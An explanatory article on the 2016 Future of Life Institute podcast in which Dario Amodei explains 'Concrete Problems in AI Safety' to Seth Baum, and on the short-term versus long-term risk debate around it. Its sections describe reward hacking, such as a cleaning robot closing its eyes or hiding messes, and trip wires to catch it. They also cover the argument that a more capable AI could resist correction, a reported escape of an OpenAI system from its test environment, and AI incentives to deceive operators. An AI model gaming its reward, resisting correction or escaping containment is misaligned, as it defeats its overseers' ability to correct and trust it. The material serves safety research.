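# Dario Amodei and Seth Baum on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Future of Life Institute Podcast, 2016)

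## The episode, its speakers and the dispute behind it

The Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016) is a podcast episode about how AI systems can do harm by accident and how much attention the far future of AI deserves. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released it on 30 August 2016 and put a transcript online the next day. Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who had just moved from Google to the research laboratory OpenAI, explains a paper on accidents that he and five colleagues had published in June. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asks the questions.

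The episode is an interview rather than a debate. In the transcript of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Ariel Conn (2016) introduces the two men for the institute, hands over to Baum and returns only to thank them. Baum's own opinions appear mostly in how he frames questions and restates answers, and he rarely presses Amodei. The episode includes little of the full case for working directly on long-term risk, although Baum was studying that risk at the time.

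### The basic terms

Nearly everything in the conversation concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report published six weeks after the episode, uses the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past log-ins, each labeled as fraudulent or not, and sets some aside for testing. It then picks a model, which is a mathematical rule with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them.

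An objective function gives every setting of those parameters a score. The score is typically higher when the model's classifications match the labels and when the rule is simpler. During training, the computer tries to find the parameters θ that make the score, J(θ), as large as possible. The objective function is the formal measure of success, and training uses no other information about what the designer wanted. Testing the rule on the log-ins that were kept back then shows whether it works on new cases. Amodei's examples of objective functions are the share of words that a speech recognizer gets right, the share of images that a classifier puts in the correct class, and the probability that a Go program wins its game.

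In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that get more of it. The institute's glossary for the episode compares this to training a dog. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, became better at the game than any of its programmers by playing it repeatedly and learning from each win or loss.

Superintelligence means AI that is more capable than humans in all fields. No system in 2016 came close. AlphaGo could beat the best human players at Go but, according to the glossary, could not play Monopoly. The glossary defines short-term concerns as problems that researchers expected within 5 to 10 years, such as lost jobs, biased programs and decisions that nobody can trace. Long-term concerns involve the more advanced systems that might start to arrive in 10 to 30 years. The glossary describes them as mostly the same concerns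 with worse consequences, a view that many people on both sides of the dispute rejected.

### Amodei, Baum and the institute

Amodei had worked in AI for a couple of years, first at the Chinese company Baidu and then at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. He traced his interest in safety to the brittleness of the systems around him. A speech recognizer trained on unaccented Americans in quiet rooms could nearly match a human listener but fail badly on an accent or a noisy recording. At Google he saw the company's photo software label people of color as gorillas, which he blamed on both the classifier and its training data. The case is more worrying because, according to the National Science and Technology Council, the developers had tested the software and it was accurate on a high percentage of all photos.

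In the year before the interview, Amodei had become particularly interested in reinforcement learning because engineers use it where software controls physical things. He mentioned robots, self-driving cars and Google's recent announcement that it was using the method to manage power in its data centers. He thought most of what could go wrong in such systems was mundane, but he wanted principled ways to reduce the risk, or some theoretical basis for a guarantee. He also thought the stakes would rise as the systems grew more powerful.

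Amodei is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, many of the company's early staff had already worked together on projects including the 2016 paper.

Baum's background was further from AI. Baum (2025), in his *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a master's degree in electrical engineering and a doctorate in geography, with a dissertation on climate change assessment. In 2011 he co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that works on threats to civilization such as nuclear war and climate change, and he has run it since. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, quotes his description of its main AI project: "risk analysis for computers taking over the world and killing everyone." His team broke the catastrophe into steps by asking whether anyone can build a superintelligence, whether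 people will build it, whether they will lose control of it and, if so, whether it will be harmful and whether anything will deter it. Baum admitted that the usual method of risk analysis, studying past cases, was no use for an event that had never happened, so his team had to work from expert opinion and fragments of evidence. Amodei, by contrast, wanted problems that he could test on a machine.

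The $100,000 for that project came in 2015 through the Future of Life Institute, from a program that Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded. The institute was founded in 2014, and HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* credits it with steering an open letter on robust and beneficial AI that more than 6,000 people signed. The institute hosting the podcast was therefore also funding Baum, the interviewer, and both had reasons to take superintelligence seriously. Conn does not mention the grant in the recording. It hardly biases the conversation, since Baum gives Amodei so much room, but it makes Baum's restraint more noticeable.

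### The White House workshops

Conn arranged the conversation because of what she had heard officials and researchers say about AI that summer. In May 2016 the White House had announced four public workshops, which Inside Privacy (2016) listed as follows: law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, AI for social good in Washington on 7 June, safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and near-term social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. (The official report counts five because it includes a session in Palo Alto on 23 June.) Conn watched the four announced workshops. She told listeners that speakers kept insisting the discussion should stick to short-term issues, but then described research that raised questions of control, transparency and bias. Those questions seemed to her to matter for advanced AI too, so she could not see why anyone needed to choose between short-term and long-term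 issues. She had in mind remarks such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of long-term worries to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

Her account of the first two workshops supports some of this. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reports that Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, opened the Seattle meeting by arguing that there was ample time to deal with human-level AI later, and that jobs and privacy should come first. In reply to an audience question, he added that more complex software would bring "more unexpected behavior." Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, spoke about the difficulty of making black-box programs transparent. In Washington, two White House officials described the trouble they had with inadvertently biased programs in criminal justice. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, explained one source of such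 bias in an email to Conn. Birdwatchers go where they expect birds and police patrol where they expect criminals, so the data reflect those expectations.

Some of the overlap is only in wording, though. When the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos raised "control" in Seattle, he was asking who controls the data about him. Answering that would not help much with the separate question of whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. Etzioni's remark about unexpected behavior is a much better match. So is a mistake that Stephen Smith reported from his work on traffic lights that anticipate traffic, where an early version failed to account for pedestrians. Conn saw this as a minor fault that could become grave in a more powerful system. Her observation holds when a designer has forgotten something important, but it is weaker for the rest of the list.

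Amodei had taken part in the series. The program in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists him, still with a Google Brain affiliation, at a technical workshop in Pittsburgh on 27 June, the day before the public workshop. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute spoke there the same day. Baum had also attended one of the White House events.

The White House published its conclusions on 12 October. The National Science and Technology Council judged it very unlikely that machines would broadly match or exceed human intelligence within 20 years, and its Committee on Technology said fears of superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy." It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not those fears were justified. It considered the best preparation for speculative risks to be addressing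 the security, privacy and safety risks already apparent, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities. This is close to what Amodei had told Baum in August, and the council quoted his paper's summary of its five problems in full.

The argument works only if the two kinds of risk call for the same work, and some people had told the White House that they do not. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects extracts from the public responses to a request for comments. The respondents disagreed more about how to think about the far future than about what to fund next. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the long-term problem. Its researcher Andrew Critch wrote that machine learning had advanced by building things and seeing what happened. He thought this approach was useful for the present but unacceptable for the final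 development of superintelligent machines, so theorists should start now on ways to reason about such a machine before anyone switches it on. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional society in the field, wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, but also called research on safer AI methods urgent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to start the debate over superintelligence, sent a list of four research topics ready for funding, two of which, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also on Amodei's list of five.

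### The paper and the gap it was meant to fill

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues define accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may result from poor design of real-world AI systems. They leave privacy, security, fairness and economic effects to others. Their five research problems include robots breaking things nobody told them to protect and systems meeting conditions unlike those of their training. They say they took up the subject when they did because reinforcement learning was showing more promise, researchers were placing systems in more complicated environments, and those systems were gaining autonomy. A program that only makes recommendations to a person can do limited damage, but one that runs an industrial process can cause harm that people may be unable to correct.

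Amodei told Baum that he had started by reading the existing work. He found a fair amount of technical research on the separate problems that worried him, but it was scattered across largely unrelated parts of the literature, and much of it was tied to particular applications. A lot of it also predated the advances in neural networks of the previous three or four years. He had also read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who both wrote from outside machine learning about AI smarter than humans. He found them thought-provoking, but in his own research he preferred to study systems that people could build then or within a few years, and to draw general lessons from how those systems go wrong. The paper was meant to fall between these two bodies of work, reviewing the technical literature and setting an agenda for more technical research.

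"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is blunter about the far future. It says that discussing accidents doesn't require invoking superintelligent agents, and that doing so could lead to speculative discussions "that lack precision." But it predicts that the same basic challenges will become more important as AI improves.

Amodei and his main co-author, Chris Olah, described the agenda's time frame differently. Amodei told Baum that it focused on shorter-term issues. Olah had announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he called the five problems "forward thinking, long-term research questions" that were minor at present but would matter for future systems (Olah, 2016). Both descriptions fit, because the experiments were for the present but were expected to bring most of their benefit later. This combination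 also helps explain how people who agreed about little else could welcome the same paper.

### Reading the transcript

In the institute's transcript, misplaced commas in the list of co-authors make it look as if Paul Christiano was at Stanford and Jacob Steinhardt at OpenAI, and leave John Schulman with no institution. The paper's title page lists Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, Steinhardt at Stanford, Schulman at OpenAI, and Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain.

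Several slips change the sense of what the speakers said. The podcast host Zencastr carries the audio as the Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*, with a time-stamped machine transcript. That version has no speaker names and makes mistakes of its own (Baum's employer becomes the "Global Catastrophic Rift Institute"), but in these places it clearly gives the better reading:

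| Speaker and subject | Printed transcript | Machine transcript of the audio |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei on earlier safety research | "maybe there wasn't a substantial literature" | "in many cases there was a substantial literature" |
| Amodei on the same research | "a staggered nature" | "a scattered nature" |
| Amodei on what to study | "the kind of scenarios that have been built today" | "the kinds of systems we can build today" |
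| Baum on the photo software | "failing predictably" | "failing unpredictably" |
| Amodei on responding well to a new situation | "not only possible" | "not always possible" |

The Future of Life Institute's website has a nearly empty page titled *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*, dated 23 January 2026. It appears to be the 2016 episode relisted, not a new conversation.

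The transcript errors most likely to mislead are wrong speaker labels. Baum's question about reward hacking and Amodei's answer are run together under Baum's name. The answer is recognizably Amodei's because the speaker mentions what "we discuss" in the paper, which Baum did not write, and because the next line, also labeled as Baum's, is a reply to it. One of Amodei's answers about side effects is labeled "DS", which are not the initials of anyone in the recording.

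## The five problems as Amodei explained them

In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Amodei first sorted the five problems by three places where building a machine learning system can go wrong. The objective function may be wrong, so that the system scores well but does harm. The objective may be right but hard to check often, for instance because it depends on a person's judgment, so the system has to extrapolate from a few checks. Or the objective may be right, but the system can do damage while it is still learning about its surroundings. Amodei compared this last case to a child who presses a button on a stove without knowing that it lights a fire.

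Baum repeated the three back to Amodei and got the second one wrong. He described a system that has good goals but is "struggling" to fulfill them and causes a problem along the way. Amodei said "Right" but then described a system with a limited ability to assess what the right goal is. The real goal might be to keep a person happy with everything the system does. The system can't ask about every small action, so it relies on a proxy, an easier-to-check measure that is supposed to predict the person's answer. The difference matters because more skill would help a struggling system but could make a system with a bad proxy worse, since it would pursue the proxy more effectively.

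"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes the groups more sharply than Amodei did on the podcast. A wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In the third group, a system with perfect beliefs about the world would behave correctly. That group also covers poorly chosen training data and models too simple for their task. It has to be this broad because one of its two problems, distributional shift, often appears after training is over. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, written for the Future of Life Institute, gives a neater version. She treats the second and third groups as failures of extrapolation, one from limited information about the objective and the other from limited training data or an inadequate model.

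Most of the examples involve an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The explanations reflect thinking in 2016, and developers have since seen failures of these kinds in widely used models.

### Negative side effects

A robot's designers reward it only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks. Amodei pointed out that people never do just one task. A parent driving a child to school also avoids running anyone over, without needing to be told. Machine learning systems lacked this common sense.

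Even a small incentive can lead the robot to break the vase. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot earns 10 points for moving the box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, for a score of 10 − 4 = 6. A detour around the vase takes 6 steps and scores 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot breaks the vase to save two steps. If the designers subtract a penalty P for a broken vase, the direct route scores 6 − P, and the detour scores higher when P is above 2.

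This works for a vase that the designers thought of, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything that a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a penalty on any change, d(sᵢ, s₀), which measures the distance between the present state of the room and its starting state. They call this very naive, and the invented example shows why. Suppose the robot loses P points for every object that isn't as it was at the start. The box now counts too, so the direct route scores 6 − 2P, the detour scores 4 − P and standing still scores 0. The detour scores highest only when P is between 2 and 4, and above 4 the robot never moves the box. If P is 3 and a colleague moves a chair that the robot can put back in two steps, the robot loses 2 points by putting it back and 3 by leaving it. The robot would undo anyone's changes whenever doing so lost it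 fewer points than the penalty.

A better baseline is the state the room would have reached if the robot had stayed passive. The colleague would have moved the chair anyway, so the robot loses nothing by leaving it. But "passive" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more harm than one that keeps going. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room. For example, a spinning fan could count as an unchanging object or as one that changes all the time.

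Another proposal is to penalize the robot's potential influence using a quantity called empowerment, which measures in bits how precisely the robot's possible actions control what happens next. But empowerment doesn't measure how serious the effects are, so a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not press it. A crude version of the penalty could also reward the robot for smashing a vase now, because that removes the option of smashing it later.

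### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the system gets a high score without doing its job, unlike the robot that broke the vase, which did move the box. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes could close its eyes or shovel the messes into a closet. Amodei compared it to a dishonest cleaner whose employer never looks in the closet. Conn's glossary gives the example of a robot that throws away all the messes so that it can't see them, but that sounds a lot like actual cleaning. The robot's reward depends on its camera's imperfect view of the office, and its designers often have no better measure.

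This had already happened by 2016. Amodei and colleagues cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. Reinforcement learning systems had also won video games by exploiting glitches.

One general cause is Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Suppose a designer notices that robots normally clean better when they use more bleach, and so rewards a robot for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The designer's observation was correct, but it came from robots that weren't rewarded for using bleach, so observing more of them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

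Capping the reward is a simple way to remove the incentive for strange strategies that have a tiny chance of an enormous reward. It doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes, because that robot gets the same reward as one with its eyes open in a spotless room, and any cap would affect both equally. A cap on the reward for each step would also allow a robot to keep making messes and cleaning them up, so designers might need to cap the total.

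Designers could also combine several measures, since fooling all of them should be harder than fooling one. That helps only if the measures fail independently, and a robot that closes its eyes would defeat every measure that uses its camera. Amodei and colleagues also suggested trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that a properly behaved system would leave alone. Exploiting one sets off an alarm, though a sufficiently capable system might recognize the trap and cheat somewhere else. They thought a full solution would be very difficult.

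### Scalable oversight

The cleaning robot finds objects that might belong to someone. It could ask every possible owner about every object and always do the right thing, but nobody would buy such a robot. Amodei said that if it was going to question him every two minutes, he might as well clean the house himself. So the robot has to ask only a few times and predict the other answers, and sometimes it will throw away something a person wanted.

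Baum thought that training an AI to get this right shouldn't be too difficult. Amodei was optimistic about the cleaning robot itself but called it "a parable" about how subtle human preferences can be. A person who finds a concert ticket checks the date, because yesterday's ticket is trash and tomorrow's is valuable, even though the two look almost the same.

To study the problem, Amodei and colleagues suggest letting a system see its reward on only a random 10% of episodes (complete attempts at a task), while still judging it on all of them. If a robot cleans an office 1,000 times, for example, its owner would inspect 100 of those cleanings. The robot could learn from those 100 alone, but it would learn slowly. It could instead use the inspections to train a second model that predicts the owner's verdict, and treat the predictions as its reward for the other 900. It might find that the owner's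 answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide to the result of a detailed inspection, and that visible dirt is less accurate but easier to check. In another version, the robot chooses which cleanings the owner inspects.

A predicted reward is itself a proxy, so the problems of reward hacking apply to it too. Amodei and colleagues argue that the robot would learn not to hide a mess under the rug, because hiding it breaks the link between the owner's pleased reaction and the true evaluation. But this depends on thorough inspections. If the owner never lifts the rug, the second model learns that hidden messes are fine. Their first proposed tests, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, couldn't settle the matter, because the reward was so simple that they expected success. They planned to go on to Atari games and then to tasks with more complicated rewards.

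### Safe exploration

A system that learns by trial has to take some actions that don't look best, or it will never find better ones. Some of those actions are dangerous. A robot that has never seen an electrical outlet might try cleaning it with a wet mop. Amodei gave a more realistic example, the robot helicopter, which engineers had already built. If it crashes while experimenting with its propellers, it may break, and then it can't learn from the mistake.

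Common exploration methods did nothing to prevent this. Some had the system occasionally act at random, and others had it treat anything it hadn't tried as promising, which would make the outlet more attractive. Yet a little knowledge is often enough to tell which experiments are safe. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about one.

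Engineers mostly wrote rules by hand. When the helicopter gets too close to the ground, a fixed routine overrides what the helicopter has learned and makes it climb. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. A system that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for its designers to list, just as there are too many vases to list.

A system that explores in a simulation can crash without doing damage, but no simulator captures every complex situation, and the danger may lie in what it leaves out. Designers can also let a system experiment freely wherever mistakes are recoverable. A drone high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or a backup program has time to rescue it. But someone has to know where the safe region ends. Asking a person to approve each risky action brings back the oversight problem, since there may be too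 many actions to review, or they may come too fast. Amodei told Baum that researchers had already done a lot of work on safe exploration. Many of the methods, however, had not yet been used with deep neural networks.

### Distributional shift

A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use chemicals that are much too harsh for an office. Amodei knew the same problem from speech recognition. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper he co-wrote at Baidu, compares its system with paid human transcribers. These are the percentages of words that each got wrong:

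| Test recordings | System | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| News articles read in quiet conditions | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| News articles read in real noisy places | 21.79 | 11.84 |

The human results complicate Amodei's story a little. The transcribers, who were mostly in the United States, did almost as badly as the system on Indian accents, so unfamiliar speech is hard for people too. Noise reduced the system's accuracy much more than theirs. Amodei and colleagues were most bothered that speech systems were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. They wanted a system to often perform well on new data, and to detect when it was performing badly.

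Amodei's other example was the Google Photos mislabeling. Jacky Alciné, a software developer, discovered it in 2015 in photos of himself and a friend, who are both Black. According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, the company said it was appalled and promised longer-term work on recognizing dark-skinned faces. Amodei told Baum that the software had seen monkeys but had never seen a person with a different skin color, and that it should have noticed it was looking at something unfamiliar. His "never" may be too strong, since in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former Google employees blame too few photos of Black people in the training data and too few employees testing the feature before its release.

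Google stopped the app from labeling anything as a gorilla. Eight years later, The New York Times searched a test collection that included gorillas, chimpanzees and other primates, and the only primates the app found were lemurs. Like the helicopter's hand-written rule, Google's block prevents one known failure without solving the general problem. The newspaper also reports that, years after the incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal testing, though the company fixed this before release.

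When designers know how conditions in use will differ from training, they can try to correct for it with importance weights. Let p₀(x) be the probability of an input x in the training data and p*(x) its probability in use. Each training example then counts in proportion to

w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x),

so an input that is twice as common in use counts double. The method assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues call this a strong assumption that nobody can test, which means that the method could fail silently.

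The weights also become unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, explain the standard way to measure this. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is roughly the number of examples from the new setting that would be as informative as the weighted ones. (They divide it by the number of examples to get a share.) As an invented case, take 1,000 training recordings for a speech system whose users will be in noisy places half the time:

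| Quiet and noisy recordings in training | Weight of each noisy one | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 1.25 | 960 |
| 900 and 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 990 and 10 | 50 | about 40 |

In the last row, each of the ten noisy recordings makes up 5% of the total weight, so one more failure among them raises the system's estimated failure rate by five percentage points. With no noisy recordings, p₀ is zero for noisy speech and there is nothing to reweight. The two accounts of Google Photos differ on whether the training data had too few photos of Black people or none at all. Weights might have helped somewhat in the first case but would have been useless in the second.

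The distributions don't need to be far apart for this to happen. In *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias*, Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017) work through a case with two bell curves whose centers are one unit apart. The variance of the weights is about 1.7 when both curves have a standard deviation of 1, but it becomes infinite if the training curve's standard deviation falls to about 0.71. Extra features can also make the problem worse. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features never increases the effective share of the sample in the long run. If ten independent features each leave an effective share of 80%, together they leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and a photograph has far more than ten features.

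The alternative is to train on many kinds of data from the start. *Deep Speech 2* cut the error rate on Indian accents from its predecessor's 45.35% to 22.44%, helped by more accented speech in training and a better network. But engineers can only collect recordings of conditions they have thought of. For everything else, Amodei hoped systems could at least recognize an unfamiliar input and become cautious, perhaps by asking a person, though there may be no time for that in an emergency.

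### Genies and children

When Amodei described the vase, Baum said it sounded like the classic story of the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded. Amodei agreed that the systems of the day were often that literal, and hoped that later ones would have more common sense. The comparison fits a wrong objective well enough, although a genie understands the wish and the box-moving robot only had a number to increase. It doesn't fit the third group, where the helicopter's objective is fine but it crashes because it hasn't learned to fly.

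Baum's comparison with children applies to more of the five problems. Amodei encouraged it by recalling Cory Doctorow's Boing Boing post *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers* (2016), which likens the problems to the contents of parenting and management books. The post's example of human reward hacking is the mortgage brokers who earned big commissions by mis-selling subprime loans. Amodei said AI systems were a bit like savants, or small children who lack common sense but learn voraciously. But when Baum concluded that AI systems were "already not so different from us," Amodei called them "very limited systems", nowhere near the range of human behavior, and said that their problems in learning a specific task often, but not always, have human analogies.

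Research from that year supports his caution. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) compares people with a neural network that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. On Frostbite, a game about building an igloo, the network played for about 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional gamer who had played for about two. Later versions reached as high as 96%, but one of them was barely better than random play after two hours. By the age of two months, infants expect objects to be solid and to persist, and they soon expect other people to have goals. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person brings years of experience to a new game and the network starts from nothing. The paper replies that the comparison is meant to show this difference.

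Designers can borrow only some methods from parents. The Boing Boing post mentions a school of parenting that lets children learn from the natural consequences of their actions, short of lasting harm. A child can learn a lot about stoves from one warning or one mild burn because the child already knows something about objects and about what other people intend. The robots of 2016 had almost none of that knowledge. Baum also gives the example of a mischievous student who writes the words "the answer" in the space for the answer to a math problem. The student gets no marks because a teacher reads the page, whereas the robot that closes its eyes still gets its full reward.

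## Four positions on short-term and long-term risk

Hardly anyone in 2016 argued against building robots that avoid breaking vases, but researchers disagreed about whether to start work yet on the risks from machines far more capable than people and, if so, where to begin. Amodei and Baum each proposed an answer that they hoped would suit two older camps, which mostly failed to engage with each other's arguments.

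### Present systems first

The comparison with Mars comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined a Mars colony hundreds of years from now where people are dying of pollution. Those deaths would matter, he said, but nobody can work on the problem productively today. His argument is about what researchers can usefully do, and it doesn't depend on how bad the outcome would be.

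He also had a technical reason. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. Ng concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. If so, anyone designing safeguards at the time would be designing them for a machine whose workings nobody knew. "The future is so uncertain," he told Garling (2015), in *Andrew Ng*, and he said he didn't know what would happen even five years ahead. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence…*, he also wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should have been preparing for lost jobs.

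But someone who can't predict the next five years can't be confident that dangerous AI is hundreds of years away. Conn gave a different reply when she introduced the podcast, asking why we shouldn't solve overpopulation now, since it is already a problem on Earth, and save the trouble later. Her reply works only if a solution for Earth would also work on Mars. Similarly, much of the dispute over Amodei's position is about whether solutions to current AI problems would also work on later ones.

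In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows a one-question survey on Oren Etzioni's behalf, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in September under a headline saying that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. In an October interview with Scientific American, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he granted that over a thousand years AI could "absolutely" spell doom, but he didn't want that discussion to distract people from jobs and weapons.

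In November the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Etzioni's survey covered timing but not danger. Russell, a prominent worrier, had himself answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted that answer as evidence against worry. Bostrom had cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers that did cover danger. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Bostrom's argument also didn't require superintelligence to be close. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and Dafoe and Russell answered that by this logic people should ignore climate change too.

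They also told a story about Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story counts against relying on an expert's dismissal, though one anecdote can't show how often experts misjudge such things.

Etzioni's response, printed below theirs, is conciliatory and rather thin. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he welcomed their agreement that claims about risk need data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. On the remaining differences he wrote that "time will tell", and he didn't address the objection that his data were about something else.

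Etzioni made a better case in 2020, in an article that a critic reprinted with comments as *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"*. He named some "canaries", abilities that would warn of human-level AI when they arrived. They included programs that set their own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation. Once one of these arrived, he argued, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic replied that such a warning is useful only if it comes near the danger, in which case the time may not be ample. To show how far off conversation was, Etzioni gave a question that Amazon's Alexa couldn't answer, about a trophy that won't fit in a suitcase "because it is too large". Current chatbots can answer it and talk at length about almost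 anything, so by his test the time for designing off-switches has begun.

Etzioni's recent views are closer to the other side's on some practical matters. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes a debate with Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. They disagreed about whether an OpenAI system or the people running it were to blame for the system's escape from its test environment that summer. But both thought that companies won't regulate themselves adequately, and that developers should limit each system's access to what it needs.

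Kate Crawford's argument depends less on dates. In her 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars while machine learning was already building racism and sexism into everyday systems. She developed the point in Nature that October with the legal scholar Ryan Calo. They cite an investigation which found that software judges used to predict reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as white ones. They also describe a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care.

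Amodei could have used the pneumonia program as an example of an accident caused by poor training data. Crawford and Calo looked for the cause outside the program, in the hospital's guidelines and perhaps in insurance policies. They also objected that design methods tend to assume somebody will build the system, and so don't address whether anyone should. That criticism also applies to the cleaning robot, since all five of Amodei's problems are about how to build it safely.

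Crawford and Calo's argument about distraction is less convincing, because they give no evidence that money spent on superintelligence would otherwise go to making courts fairer. Baum later argued that people who care most about the far future weigh AI against nuclear war and global warming, so the money may come from those causes instead.

### The hardest problems first

The case for starting with superintelligence combines a moral claim with a technical one. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) traces the moral claim to equality. If every life counts the same, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them than present ones. On this view, even a small chance that an AI will kill everyone deserves attention, however far off that might be. Baum noted the irony that the same principle leads some people to oppose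 racial bias in sentencing and others to treat it as a minor matter.

Etzioni called this kind of reasoning a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty justifies acting on a very improbable belief. An equally improbable god could punish the opposite behavior, so the argument could justify any behavior. This is a good objection to arguments from tiny probabilities, but it doesn't apply to people who think the probability is substantial. Etzioni's critic compared preparing for advanced AI to wearing a seatbelt.

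The technical claim is that a superintelligent system could be dangerous without malice. Dafoe and Russell thought the risk came from using "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", because its behavior would be hard to predict and perhaps impossible to undo. A designer can correct a bad objective in a cleaning robot, but a more intelligent system might prevent the correction, since almost any objective is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore wanted solutions before such a system existed.

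In July 2016, a month after Amodei's paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared its approach with his. According to MIRI's *New paper*, its original agenda started with the "least well-understood" long-term problems, because those seemed likely to need the most work and to change how researchers understood the whole subject. Amodei's started with the long-term problems most applicable to present systems, because they were the easiest to connect to existing research. MIRI thus counted his five problems as long-term but disagreed about where to start.

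The post also announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning, which would take about half of MIRI's time. Four of its eight topics roughly match problems on Amodei's list:

| Amodei's list | MIRI's machine learning agenda |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Impact measures, which make a system prefer actions that change little |
| Reward hacking | Goals about the world itself instead of what the sensors show |
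| Scalable oversight | Training a system to act in ways that help a person judge its work |
| Distributional shift | Noticing when the training data don't settle a case |
| Safe exploration | No match |
| No match | Imitating people reliably on difficult tasks |
| No match | Cautious concepts that leave out unusual cases |
| No match | Systems that stop once a result is good enough |
| No match | Removing a system's incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources |

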